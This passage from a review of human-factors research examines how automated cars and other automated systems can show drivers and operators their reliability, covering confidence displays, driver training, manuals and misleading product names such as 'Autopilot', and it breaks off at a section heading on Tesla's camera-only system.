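A confidence score loses this detail, but it can combine causes that have no common unit, such as fog, a worn lane marking and an unfamiliar vehicle. It can also work well when the user has to decide whether to accept the system's advice, as McGuirl and Sarter (2006) showed in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite,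 so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis makes the problem worse. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated icing encounters with an aid that diagnosed the problem. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence change from moment to moment.

The pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The others were like the driver in the earlier example who knew only the car's overall success rate. However, the pilots were flight instructors, who have far more training than most drivers, and they were waiting for a problem to diagnose.

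A summary also improved people's predictions in Sheidlower and colleagues' study of household robots. But participants had to predict success or failure, which a success rate describes directly, whereas the driver in the fog has to choose a speed.

### False precision

"Detects obstacles at 70 m" looks accurate to the nearest metre. Suppose the estimate could be wrong by 20 m either way. If the true distance were 90 m, the car would be safe at its present 108 km/h, but at 50 m it would have to slow to 78 km/h. A driver who slowed to 94 km/h, the safe speed for 70 m, might still be going much too fast. Showing a range of 50 to 90 m would be more accurate, but the driver would have to decide which end to act on. A cautious designer might show only the lower end and accept that some drivers will find the car too cautious.

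Percentages cause a different difficulty. Cha and colleagues point out that people give too little weight to differences near the ends of the scale. A fall in the success rate from 99% to 95% looks small, but it raises the expected number of failures in 1,000 situations from 10 to 50. Many driving functions work in this range most of the time, so drivers would mostly see percentages where they are least informative. "Fails five times as often as usual" would be clearer, if the system's estimates could support the claim.

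According to Cha and colleagues, people given numerical probabilities have made decisions no better, and sometimes worse, than people given words such as "likely". They also describe an experiment by Finger and Bisantz (2002), in which participants had to decide whether an object was hostile, shown as a skull and crossbones, or friendly, shown as a dove. The researchers degraded the icon more when the classification was less certain. People who saw only the degraded icons did better than those who also saw a probability. A degraded icon cannot suggest more precision than the system has, but it would not help a driver choose between 94 and 78 km/h.

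### Continuous or in steps

Suppose thickening fog steadily cuts the car's detection distance from 160 to 70 m in two minutes. A continuous bar showing this distance would drop by 0.75 m every second, and an attentive driver could see it approaching the 90 m needed to stop. A display that switches from green to red at 90 m is easier to read at a glance, but gives no notice before the car becomes unsafe. Adding an amber step at 120 m would give 40 seconds' notice. The placement of the steps therefore matters as much as their number, and it would have to change with the car's speed.

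Users may read a continuous scale as a few steps. Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, placed a half-metre strip of lights above a tablet on which 20 participants did a memory task. As a simulated car drove itself, the strip changed shade every second, on a scale from red to green. In interviews, 70% of participants said they found it hard to tell the shades apart. They saw red, yellow and green, and took these to mean "take over", "pay attention" and "all good". The constant updating also confused them.

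The simplest display has only two states. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports a simulator experiment in which a simple drawing of an uncertain face appeared in the instrument panel when the automation was uncertain about the situation. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the car's approach speed.

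Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) tested a finer scale in *Automation Transparency*. In a stationary simulator, 34 people searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h) for 20 minutes. Visibility varied in four levels between about 1,000 m and 91 m. One group saw an animated heartbeat with its rate shown beside it. The rate rose from 50 beats per minute in the clearest air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second whenever it increased.

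Both groups could see the fog if they looked up, but only participants with the heartbeat display trusted the car less and did less of the tablet task as visibility fell. They also answered more questions about their surroundings correctly than the other group when the researchers froze the simulation. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car asked everyone to take over because a stopped vehicle was 7 seconds ahead. The minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds with the display and 1.6 seconds without it. Participants with the display also swerved less sharply, though they did not start responding significantly sooner.

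This is good evidence that a display can make people adjust to conditions, but the simulated car differed from a real one in two ways. The researchers tied the displayed heartbeat directly to the simulated visibility, so the car's self-assessment was never wrong. The car also detected the stopped vehicle 7 seconds ahead, which at 70 mph is about 220 m, more than twice the distance at which a driver could have seen it. A car whose sensors worked less well in the fog would have alerted the driver much later.

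Kunze and colleagues argue that a display with several levels helps users distinguish between degrees of ability. They did not compare the heartbeat display with a two-state one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the extra levels. Three or four levels seem sensible for a driver who is doing something else. A continuous scale is easier to justify for someone who watches the display as part of the job, such as an operator at a control desk.

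### Sight, sound or touch

Visual displays can draw the driver's attention away from the road and from whatever else they are looking at. Kunze and colleagues found that participants spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat before the request to take over. That is about 7 seconds in every minute, or 225 m of road at 70 mph. These participants reported significantly more effort than the other group and disliked having to keep checking for changes. They also solved fewer tablet tasks, even in the clearest air, when there was no degradation to notice.

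When the thick fog arrived, however, the road's share of drivers' gaze rose by about 22 percentage points, and the tablet's share fell by a similar amount. The display therefore draws their eyes from the road mainly in good weather, when it has nothing new to show. Most people do most of their driving in good weather, so they might well stop checking the display. Kunze and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who monitored such a display for long periods missed changes in it.

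*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator experiment with 59 drivers, some of whom had seven bars on the instrument panel showing how well the car could cope with snow. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than the control group but took over faster when necessary. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the display made people look at the road more in fog and did not make them take over significantly faster.

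These results conflict less than they seem to. A driver who follows such a display should look away more when conditions are good and less when they are bad, so how much the driver looks away overall depends on how much of the test takes place in each. The tablet task may explain the difference in speed. Kunze and colleagues suggest that it kept both groups from becoming drowsy and left less room for improvement. The longer glances in the snow experiment are still a risk on a real road, because a driver who watches the bars instead of the snow relies on the system's self-assessment being right.

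A display that people can notice without looking straight at it should take less attention. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, used a simulator to compare a peripheral display of this kind with the heartbeat display. With the peripheral display, drivers glanced at the display less often and reported less effort, while the benefits for trust and driving remained.

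Displays that use touch also leave the eyes free. In *Feeling Uncertain*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Driessen (2019) tested a belt containing 16 vibrating motors with 14 drivers in a simulator. They drove by hand at about 120 km/h in fog that limited their view to 33 m. When the system could determine which lane another vehicle was in, a motor pointing towards that lane vibrated, more strongly as the time to collision fell. In a tunnel, the system could not determine the lane of a vehicle more than 33 m away. The belt then either stayed still until the vehicle came closer or swept a vibration back and forth across the possible lanes.

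The belt's signals clearly helped even when the position was uncertain, and helped more when it was certain. For slow vehicles in the driver's lane, the minimum time to collision averaged 1.24 seconds when the belt gave no signal and 2.59 seconds when it signalled the uncertain position. It was 3.9 seconds on an open road where the system could always identify the lane.

The comparison does not isolate the benefit of showing uncertainty, because the sweeping vibration also came much earlier. For a driver at 120 km/h approaching a vehicle at 80 km/h, the belt began its sweep at a distance of 100 m, 9 seconds before a collision, whereas the silent version first vibrated at 33 m, 3 seconds before. A belt that gave an early but falsely precise signal might have produced a similar gain, at least until it pointed to the wrong lane.

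On a scale from −2 to 2, the drivers rated the usefulness of the sweeping signal at 1.37 in fog but only 0.16 in rain that did not block their view. One driver could not tell whether the belt was signalling uncertainty on purpose. Another would have liked such a device but expected to be tempted to drive faster with it. All 14 drivers were students or employees at the site of the experiment, and 13 were men.

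A driver who is reading a message can still hear a sound. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, found in simulator experiments that announcing the car's manoeuvres by sound raised trust and acceptance. But manoeuvres are brief, whereas fog can degrade the system for an hour, and a tone that lasted that long would soon become irritating.

Faltaous and colleagues report that most of their participants wanted something other than a visual display because their eyes were already busy, but that participants also called a visual display the least annoying choice for long journeys. The researchers recommend showing reliability visually and keeping sound or vibration for hand-over requests, so that drivers can tell the two apart. In the fog scene, a small amber light could appear at the edge of the driver's view while the detection distance shrinks,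 and a short sound could play when that distance falls below the stopping distance.

### One indicator or one for each function

Fog affects some of an automated car's functions more than others. Lane centring may still work well when the car can no longer detect a stationary vehicle in time to stop. A single indicator that averages the performance of the two functions understates the danger of a collision. An indicator that shows only the weaker function's performance is safer, but the driver may think the steering is failing and take over when the car is still steering well.

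Separate indicators for each function would help drivers trust the functions to different degrees, but they take longer to read. Three functions with three levels each give 27 possible combinations. In a simulator study for his thesis, Kunze found that designers need to consider workload in particular when they make a display more detailed. He then developed a concept that overlays the information on the driver's view of the road, and asked people to sort possible visual cues from low to high uncertainty. They ordered changes of colour and animation consistently. This shows that people can rank the cues, but the task did not test whether they can read several of them while driving.

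As a compromise, the display could show a single indicator for the weakest safety-critical function and name that function when it deteriorates. In the fog scene, a green light might change to the words "obstacle detection limited". This keeps the display simple in good weather, but a driver who has rarely seen the message may take longer to understand it.

### Adding reasons and forecasts

Robot operators often have a screen and make decisions about the robot's plans, so a display can show more than the robot's current ability. The US Army has studied how much more information is useful, using the SAT model's levels of status, reasoning and projection.

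In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it. The students were in three groups of 15. The first group saw coloured icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications. The second group also saw zones on the map that could help or hinder the robot, such as areas of rough terrain or enemy shelling. The third group also saw a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of its route, and less certain zones appeared fainter.

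The main analysis compared all groups on four questions. Average scores were 78% in the first two groups and 76% in the third. A combined statistical test showed a difference, but no follow-up comparison between groups was significant. Reported workload did not differ significantly either. When asked what they had found useful, 12 of the 15 students in the third group named the current status icons. None named the forecast or the uncertain zones, which only their group had.

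Boyce and colleagues say the experiment is better suited as a pilot study because the groups were so small. The task may be an even bigger limitation. The students only watched and answered questions, so they had no reason to plan ahead and little use for a forecast.

In two later experiments, summarised by Cha and colleagues, participants decided whether to accept planning software's choice between two plans for unmanned vehicles protecting a coastal base. The recommended plan was the right choice in five-eighths of the trials. In the rest, participants received news that the software lacked, such as a change in the weather, and the other plan was better.

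In the first of these experiments, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), participants made better decisions when they were shown the software's reasoning. Adding projections, one of which was marked as uncertain, made little further difference. In the second, by Stowers and colleagues, participants did best when the display marked what was uncertain and included a line of text explaining why, for example because the condition of a road was unknown. They could then compare the information the software lacked with the news they had received. Both experiments used university participants and a simplified version of the military interface.

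More detail can also slow people down. *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) tested displays for planning drone searches for lost people. Participants made the most accurate decisions with the most detailed display, but also the slowest. Their ratings of how well they understood the software rose with the amount of detail up to a point and then fell. In Wang's second study, however, the most detailed of the fixed displays received the highest ratings, so how much detail is too much evidently depends on the task. A search planner may be willing to spend another ten seconds on a better decision, but the car in the fog travels 300 m in that time.

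*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people supervised a system or responded to its proposals. The results varied considerably with the task and with how closely designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

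The heartbeat display may have increased effort because the driver had to look away from another task to see it. Many displays for operators did not increase effort, perhaps because an operator choosing between two plans is already looking at the screen where the reasons appear. Emergencies may be an exception, because they leave even operators little time to read an explanation.

### Higher trust without better judgement

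The experiments produced conflicting results on whether such displays raise trust. Drivers in Beller and colleagues' experiment trusted the car more with the uncertainty symbol, while drivers in Helldin and colleagues' experiment trusted it less with the bars. In Kunze and colleagues' experiment, trust depended on visibility.

A display that improves calibration could raise average trust, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose that drivers without a display rate their trust in the car at 70 out of 100 in all weather, and drivers with one rate it at 85 in clear air and 45 in fog. If researchers collect 80% of the ratings in clear air, the average with the display is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 45 = 77, and trust seems to have risen. If they collect 80% in fog, the average is 53, and trust seems to have fallen. Researchers therefore cannot tell from an average trust score whether a display works, but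 they can at least tell from separate scores for each condition whether trust moves in the right direction.

Some displays appear to raise trust without helping people decide better. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, adding projections increased trust but hardly changed performance. In Boyce and colleagues' study of students, trust rose only in the group that saw the robot's reasoning, by about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 77, and that group's awareness of the robot was no better. The researchers did not vary how reliable the robot was, so it is unknown whether the extra trust was justified.

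Wang suggests that people may take any reasonable disclosure as a sign of goodwill. If so, a display could win trust just by seeming open, which would suit a manufacturer better than a display that makes drivers wary. Faltaous and colleagues note that showing a car's limits could reduce trust in its maker, especially if that maker is the first to do it. All 20 of their participants wanted the car to communicate its reliability, but one added, "Not much, otherwise I will not trust the car at all."

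In their experiment, the strip of lights also stayed in its reddish or greenish range for long stretches, while the car handled 70% of encounters correctly in both cases. Most participants noticed no difference in how the car drove. Oddly, they said they trusted it more when the lights were reddish, perhaps because the car did better than the lights had led them to expect. If the displays had been judged only by a trust questionnaire, the lights that understated the car's ability would have seemed better.

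Researchers can test for this by including a display that looks informative but isn't, like the random confidence reports in Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's robot experiment. The main driving experiments compared a correct display with no display or a less informative one. They show that drivers respond to a correct display in a simulator, usually within a session of an hour or two. Simulator experiments with 14 or 34 people cannot show how drivers would respond after months with a display that is sometimes wrong.

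## Training, manuals and product names

Even a good display helps drivers only if they know what its messages imply. They can learn this from a course or the manual, but many start with little more than the product's name and advertising.

### What drivers need to learn

A driver needs to know which conditions impair the system, why they affect its sensors, how to recognise them while driving and what to do. For example, fog impairs a camera-based lane-keeping system because the camera needs contrast between the paint and the road. A driver who understands this can work out that a wet road at night may cause trouble too, even if the training didn't cover it.

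Recognising the condition is harder to teach. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a short script to tell drivers that the camera may not detect lane markings in fog and that they should be ready to steer. The script didn't specify how thick the fog has to be. For manual driving, German drivers learn to judge visibility by the roadside posts, which usually stand 50 m apart. If they can see less than 50 m in fog, they may not exceed 50 km/h. A similar rule for an automated car would have to allow for sensors with a shorter range than the driver's sight.

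Training can also focus on the driver's duty to supervise at all times, rather than on the system's limitations. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) summarises a 2022 experiment in which DeGuzman and Donmez compared the two approaches. Teaching responsibilities was as effective as teaching limitations at improving drivers' knowledge and their intentions to rely on the system appropriately. The participants watched videos, so the experiment did not show what they would do at the wheel. A duty to supervise is easier to remember than a long list of limitations, but it doesn't help a driver decide when to switch the system off.

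### Manuals, tutorials and practice

Manuals are the most widely available form of training, and they differ a great deal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues reviewed manuals from 12 carmakers and found adaptive cruise control under names such as "Dynamic Radar Cruise Control", "Distronic Plus" and "Smart Cruise Control". Activation speeds ranged from 25 to 45 mph for adaptive cruise control and from 32 to 90 mph for lane keeping. A driver who changes cars may therefore have to learn a new name and new limits for what looks like the same function.

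Earlier studies of manuals had mixed results. Boelhouwer and colleagues (2019) found that information from owners' manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. Forster and colleagues (2019) found that both a manual and an interactive tutorial improved knowledge and performance, though the tutorial was better for changes between level 2 and level 3. Noble and colleagues (2019) compared manuals with multimedia training and found limited gains in knowledge and almost no change in behaviour.

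In some comparisons, practice worked better than reading or watching a video. Koustanaï and colleagues (2012) found that drivers who practised with a collision warning in a simulator understood it better and drove more safely than those who only read about it. Singer and Jenness (2020) found that drivers used a level 2 system better after instruction in a real car than after a manual or a video. The type of training made no significant difference to their knowledge, so drivers can apparently become better at operating a system without scoring higher on a test about it.

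### Manual, illustrated summary or simulator

Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared three kinds of 30-minute training among 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Twelve read extracts from manuals, twelve studied an illustrated summary on a tablet, and twelve drove through eight situations in a simulator, including fog, faded markings, a motorcycle ahead, a stationary vehicle and a lane closed by cones.

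All of them answered a quiz before the training, straight after it, and again within a week. The table shows the scores that the researchers' statistical models imply for a middle-aged woman. The researchers found no significant effect of age or sex on the scores.

| Training | True/false: before, after, within a week | Multiple choice: before, after, within a week |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 64%, 92%, 89% | 17%, 66%, 63% |
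| Illustrated summary | 68%, 86%, 89% | 16%, 83%, 76% |
| Simulator | 64%, 75%, 81% | 24%, 64%, 66% |

Straight after training, the summary group had gained more on the multiple-choice questions than the manual group, and the simulator group had gained less on the true/false questions. By the last quiz, neither difference was statistically significant. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences.

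The manual may not work as well for ordinary owners, because these participants had set aside half an hour to read the relevant pages. They also took the last quiz straight after a drive of about 37 minutes in a car with both functions, with an experimenter who answered questions. The drive may have refreshed what they had learned, so the scores don't show how much they would have remembered without it.

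On that drive, the summary group switched on lane keeping 1.40 times as often as the manual group, and adaptive cruise control 1.45 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer use, but the number of activations is weak evidence of safety. A driver could have many activations from carefully switching lane keeping off before each sharp bend and on again afterwards, or from repeatedly switching it back on where the markings are too faint. Researchers would have to record where each activation took place to distinguish these cases.

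### The AAA Foundation's experiments

In 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published two larger experiments in which Zhang, Kim and Brennan measured participants' knowledge and decisions. Each experiment had 60 participants, recruited around a university town in Pennsylvania, who learned about adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance and a level 2 system that combined speed control with lane centring.

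#### Content and feedback

The first experiment varied the content of the training. All participants watched a video about how to operate the functions and where they fail. One group of 20 received only this training. A second group also learned about overtrust, distraction and loss of awareness. A third received feedback on a test they had taken before the video. Software showed them the right answers, and an experimenter explained their mistakes.

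Averaged over the three functions, test scores rose by about 11 percentage points in each of the first two groups and by 19 in the feedback group. This advantage came mainly from questions about adaptive cruise control, where the feedback group's average rose from 62% to 91%. However, the test after the video repeated the questions from the one before it. The feedback group had already seen the answers, so part of its gain may come from remembering them rather than from better understanding. A test with new questions could have distinguished memory from understanding.

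Participants then drove in a simulator, where they had to switch a function off when they thought it had reached a limit. The groups made the correct decision in 68–72% of cases, with no significant differences between them. Accuracy varied much more between situations. Participants were right 98% of the time in heavy traffic, but only 48% with faded lane markings and 43% in a dark tunnel.

Those who correctly switched a function off took about 10 seconds on average. A car at 100 km/h travels about 280 m in that time. Most switched the function off after the limiting condition had begun.

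The group that had learned about overtrust and distraction steered more steadily than the feedback group, with a lane position that varied by about 9 cm less. The training may have caused this, but the researchers had not measured the participants' driving beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start.

#### Videos and real cars

The second experiment had four groups of 15. Two trained with videos, one by watching them and the other by answering questions about driving scenes. The other two trained in a real car on a one-mile test track with roadworks and a sharp bend. Participants in one of these groups sat beside an experimenter who demonstrated the functions, and those in the other drove the car themselves. All four groups then faced nine situations in the simulator.

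The table averages the quiz scores over the three functions and adds up the correct decisions.

| Training | Quiz before | Quiz after | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a video | 71% | 85% | 96 of 135 (71%) |
| Interactive video | 76% | 89% | 94 of 135 (70%) |
| Demonstration in a real car | 79% | 93% | 90 of 135 (67%) |
| Driving a real car | 74% | 89% | 92 of 135 (68%) |

Zhang, Kim and Brennan conclude that training in a real car improved knowledge more than video training did. They adjusted for scores before training, because people who start with a high score have less room to improve. Without that adjustment, the average gain was about 14 points in every group. The advantage of the real car is therefore modest at best, and it did not lead to more correct decisions.

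The researchers also tentatively suggest that real-car training may help most in situations like those on the track. The counts support this only weakly. With the level 2 system in a sharp bend, 29 of the 30 drivers trained in a real car decided correctly, compared with 23 of the 30 trained by video. But with adaptive cruise control in a sharp bend, and with the level 2 system at roadworks, the number who decided correctly differed by only one between the two groups.

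The hardest situation was a vehicle ahead hiding a lane marking. Only 10 of 60 drivers responded correctly, compared with 49 when the markings were faded and 49 in fog. Drivers who know that lane keeping needs visible markings may still not notice that another vehicle is covering one. Training would probably have to show them such scenes repeatedly, along with similar scenes that require no action.

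#### What counted as a correct decision

In the first experiment, the functions kept working in every situation. If a driver left lane keeping on in fog, the car held its lane, but the researchers still recorded a mistake. A few participants said afterwards that they had left a function on because nothing went wrong. Drivers may do the same on real roads, where a system often works outside its stated limits, but the score doesn't distinguish them from drivers who don't know the limit.

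The second experiment included one real malfunction, in which adaptive cruise control failed to keep its distance in heavy traffic. In that situation, 54 of 60 drivers responded correctly, but there were 8 collisions. Another 12 collisions occurred in sharp bends with adaptive cruise control on. Some drivers apparently expected it to slow down for the bend, even though the training had covered sharp bends.

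The two experiments found no detectable difference between the kinds of training in their effect on decisions. Neither had an untrained group, so they cannot show whether training improved decisions.

### Brief instruction and direct experience

A Japanese simulator experiment tested the effect of a five-minute briefing on 55 people who had never used a level 2 system. One group heard only that the car would drive itself and that they had to watch the road and take over when alerted. A second group learned how the cameras detect vehicles and why bad weather reduces their accuracy. The third learned much the same facts, presented as limits to watch for.

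Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. The average rose from 54 before the briefing to 58 after it, and then to 69 after a short practice drive with the automation. It stayed at about that level after the 15-minute main drive. The type of briefing had no significant effect on this pattern. A few minutes of smooth driving evidently raised trust more than any of the explanations did.

At the end of the main drive, the car ahead braked harder than the system could, and an alert prompted participants to take over. The group that had learned how the system works responded in a median of 2.1 seconds, and the group that had learned its limits took 2.8 seconds. At the simulated speed of 80 km/h, this difference corresponds to about 14 m. The group with the minimal briefing took 2.7 seconds and did not differ significantly from either. Earlier in the drive, the group that had learned how the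 system works also looked longer at the car's displays.

This result favours explaining how a system works over listing its limits, but the test gave the explanation an advantage. The weather was good throughout, so the warnings about rain and fog were no use. The briefing on limits also gave little advice on detecting them. The result might have been different if the car had driven into fog without an alert.

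Participants whose trust grew more tended to report more mind-wandering. The correlation was 0.30, so one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The correlation also doesn't show which caused which.

Practice that includes a takeover may reduce this risk. In *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), 26 students practised for five minutes in a simulated level 3 car and responded to one hand-over request. In the four requests that followed, students with higher trust did not take significantly longer to respond, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest delay. All the students had practised, so the experiment can't show whether the practice explains this result.

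Encountering a system's limits can also lower trust. In the AAA Foundation's second experiment, participants who drove the real car scored 52 on a trust scale from 12 to 84, while those who used the interactive video scored 66. The researchers suggest that a short drive in an unfamiliar car may have increased uncertainty. Lower trust may also have been a sensible response to roadworks and bends that the system could not handle.

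### Correct, incomplete and incorrect descriptions

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) studied how drivers are affected when the first description they receive is wrong. They gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the system. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that did not exist. All participants then drove with the same simulated system along 56 km of motorway, three times in six weeks.

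Their mental models gradually became more like those of the group with the correct description. Trust rose steadily in that group, and it also rose, from a lower starting point, in the group that had been warned of non-existent problems. But in the group that had heard nothing about the real problems, trust fell and did not recover.

Failures that drivers knew about in advance therefore did no lasting damage to trust. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to describe limits openly. The result also suggests that an unnecessary warning does less harm than a missing one, at least when people keep using the system. A driver who switches the system off because of such a warning doesn't get the chance to learn that it was unnecessary.

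Experience could correct the descriptions in this experiment because the drives contained the real problems. On ordinary roads, a driver may go for months without meeting a stationary vehicle in fog. Drivers also tended to forget problems they had read about but not met, as drivers did in Beggiato's later on-road study.

### How long the effects last

Researchers have usually tested users' knowledge soon after training. They have tested knowledge less often after a delay, and behaviour after a delay even less often. The table shows the longest interval between training and testing in each of the main experiments.

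| Experiment | Knowledge | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Kim and Brennan | Higher in the same session | No difference in decisions between types of training, in the same session |
| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | Still higher within a week, after a drive | More activations with the illustrated summary than with the manual, within a week |
| Japanese briefing experiment | No test | Faster takeover after one briefing than another, in the same session |
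| Beggiato and Krems | Closer to the correct description after six weeks of use, but limits not met tended to fade | No comparable test of takeovers |

These experiments give good evidence that half an hour of training improves what drivers know for some days. The evidence that it changes what they do at the system's limits is much weaker, and none of the experiments tested this months later. The lack of later tests matters most for rare conditions, because a driver who learns about fog in April may not need the knowledge until November, after a summer in which the system worked well every day.

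Short reminders might help. A car could display an explanation of how fog affects its sensors before the first foggy drive of autumn, and again after a long gap. Drivers would get the explanation just before using the system, when they can compare it with the conditions on the road. Reminders would also cost less than another course, but they need testing with ordinary owners over a whole year.

### How pilots train for failed sensors

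Airline pilots train for a particular aircraft type with an instructor, and have to pass regular checks in a simulator, typically every six months, to keep flying. Car buyers get much less. According to a 2015 J.D. Power report cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, the delivery of a new car took about 30 minutes, and explaining the driving functions was only one of the things a seller had to fit into that time. (Armed forces also have formal duties to train the people who operate their systems.)

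Training for unreliable airspeed shows what a good lesson contains. Pilots learn that ice can block the speed probes, that conflicting readings are a typical sign of this, and that they must then fly without them. On the Airbus A330, the emergency procedure above 10,000 feet was to disconnect the automation, set climb thrust and hold the nose 5 degrees above the horizon. The crew could then look up the settings for level flight in a table. The procedure works because an aircraft of known weight settles at a predictable speed at a given thrust and nose angle.

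The crash of Air France 447 showed that pilots can practise such a procedure and still not recognise when to use it. After several accidents involving stalls, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule in 2013 that required airlines to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from full stalls. Airlines had until 2019 to comply, partly because many simulators could not yet reproduce a full stall realistically.

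How pilots practise also matters. A pilot who knows that a training session is about stalls does not have to work out that the aircraft is stalling. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded quickly and similarly when an emergency occurred in the way they knew from training, but more slowly and with more variation when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly.

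Drivers' training has the same weakness. Participants in the AAA Foundation's experiments knew that the simulator would test the limits they had just learned about, and still recognised many of them late or not at all. Drivers on an ordinary commute expect nothing of the kind. Simulator courses could mix limits with long stretches of normal driving and vary the signs, so that learners have to decide whether anything is wrong. (Some researchers have also tried to teach people when to rely on a software classifier.)

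Interference with satellite navigation also complicates training. Pilots learn to look for a sudden jump in position, a change in the clock, or a disagreement with other instruments, and then to navigate by motion sensors and radio beacons on the ground. False positions can also trigger false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit terrain, and pilots who often fly through an affected region may start to disregard real warnings (the cry-wolf effect). Their training therefore has to cover both the fact that false warnings occur and how to confirm that a warning is false.

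### When updates make earlier learning wrong

When a manufacturer updates a car's software, what the driver has learned may no longer apply. General Motors, for instance, has repeatedly added to the roads where its Super Cruise system works. In 2024, it announced an expansion from about 400,000 to 750,000 miles in the United States and Canada. An owner who had learned that the system was unavailable on a certain road might not try it there again, which is inconvenient but safe.

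An update that makes performance worse in some condition is more dangerous. In the earlier worked example, the car succeeded in 99% of situations in clear weather, 95% in rain and 75% in glare. Suppose an update raises success in glare to 90% but lowers it in rain to 85%. The overall success rate is now

0.85 × 99% + 0.10 × 85% + 0.05 × 90% = 97.2%

This is close to the previous 97.4%. But a driver who had learned all three original figures now underestimates the car by 15 percentage points in glare and overestimates it by 10 in rain. Failures in rain have tripled, from 5 to 15 per 1,000 situations. The driver has no reason to expect this change, and may rely on the old figures more confidently after learning them carefully.

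Release notes could help if they described how performance changed in each condition, including any where it got worse. But manufacturers have an incentive to announce only the improvements. They may also not know that an update made performance worse in one condition, unless they repeat their tests in every condition before releasing it.

Aviation handles such changes with differences training, which teaches pilots what is new when they move to another version of an aircraft. It works only if someone identifies the differences that matter. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down by itself, and left it out of the pilots' manual. Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the new one with a short computer course. After two crashes that killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration required changes to the software and, in 2020, simulator training before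 pilots could fly the aircraft again.

Drivers have no equivalent. A car could require them to read a short explanation before they first use a changed function, but if notices were frequent, drivers might dismiss them like the terms of use on a website. It would make sense to interrupt drivers only when an update changes what they should do.

### What product names suggest

Many people form expectations of a system before they open its manual, partly from its name and partly from advertising and executives' public statements, such as those from Tesla about weather. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested the effect of names in a survey of about 2,000 drivers (Teoh, *What's in a name?*, 2020). Each driver learned the names of two out of five level 2 systems, but not which company made them, and judged what would be safe to do while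 using each one.

Of the respondents, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system named "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of the other names ("Traffic Jam Assist", "Super Cruise", "Driving Assistant Plus" and "ProPILOT Assist"). About 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. All five systems required the driver to supervise.

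Some respondents would have recognised "Autopilot" as Tesla's system, so their answers may reflect news and advertising as well as the word itself. Singer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Driver expectations of a partial driving automation system in relation to branding and training* (2024) by teaching two groups about the same system under different invented names. The group whose name and training emphasised the system's capabilities became overconfident, although the information it received was accurate. But both the name and the emphasis of the training differed between the groups, so the experiment can't show how much the name contributed.

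A name's influence may also fade with use. In the IIHS survey, the name "Super Cruise" did not lead most people to think they could let go of the wheel. Yet in the later survey of regular users, more Super Cruise users than Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on mapped roads, and that everyday experience may well outweigh what the name first suggested.

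California has treated product names as a consumer protection issue. Its Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, brought a case against Tesla in 2022 over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the terms was misleading. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales.

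In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and that it would not suspend the company's licences. Tesla had already added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more capable system. Future buyers will read a different description, but people who bought under the old names may keep the expectations they formed then.

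## A camera-based driving system in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, relies on cameras alone and is a level 2 system, which means the driver has to supervise it. Since October 2024, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was engaged. It is now mainly examining whether the software detects that its cameras are impaired and alerts the driver in time.

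### From radar to cameras alone

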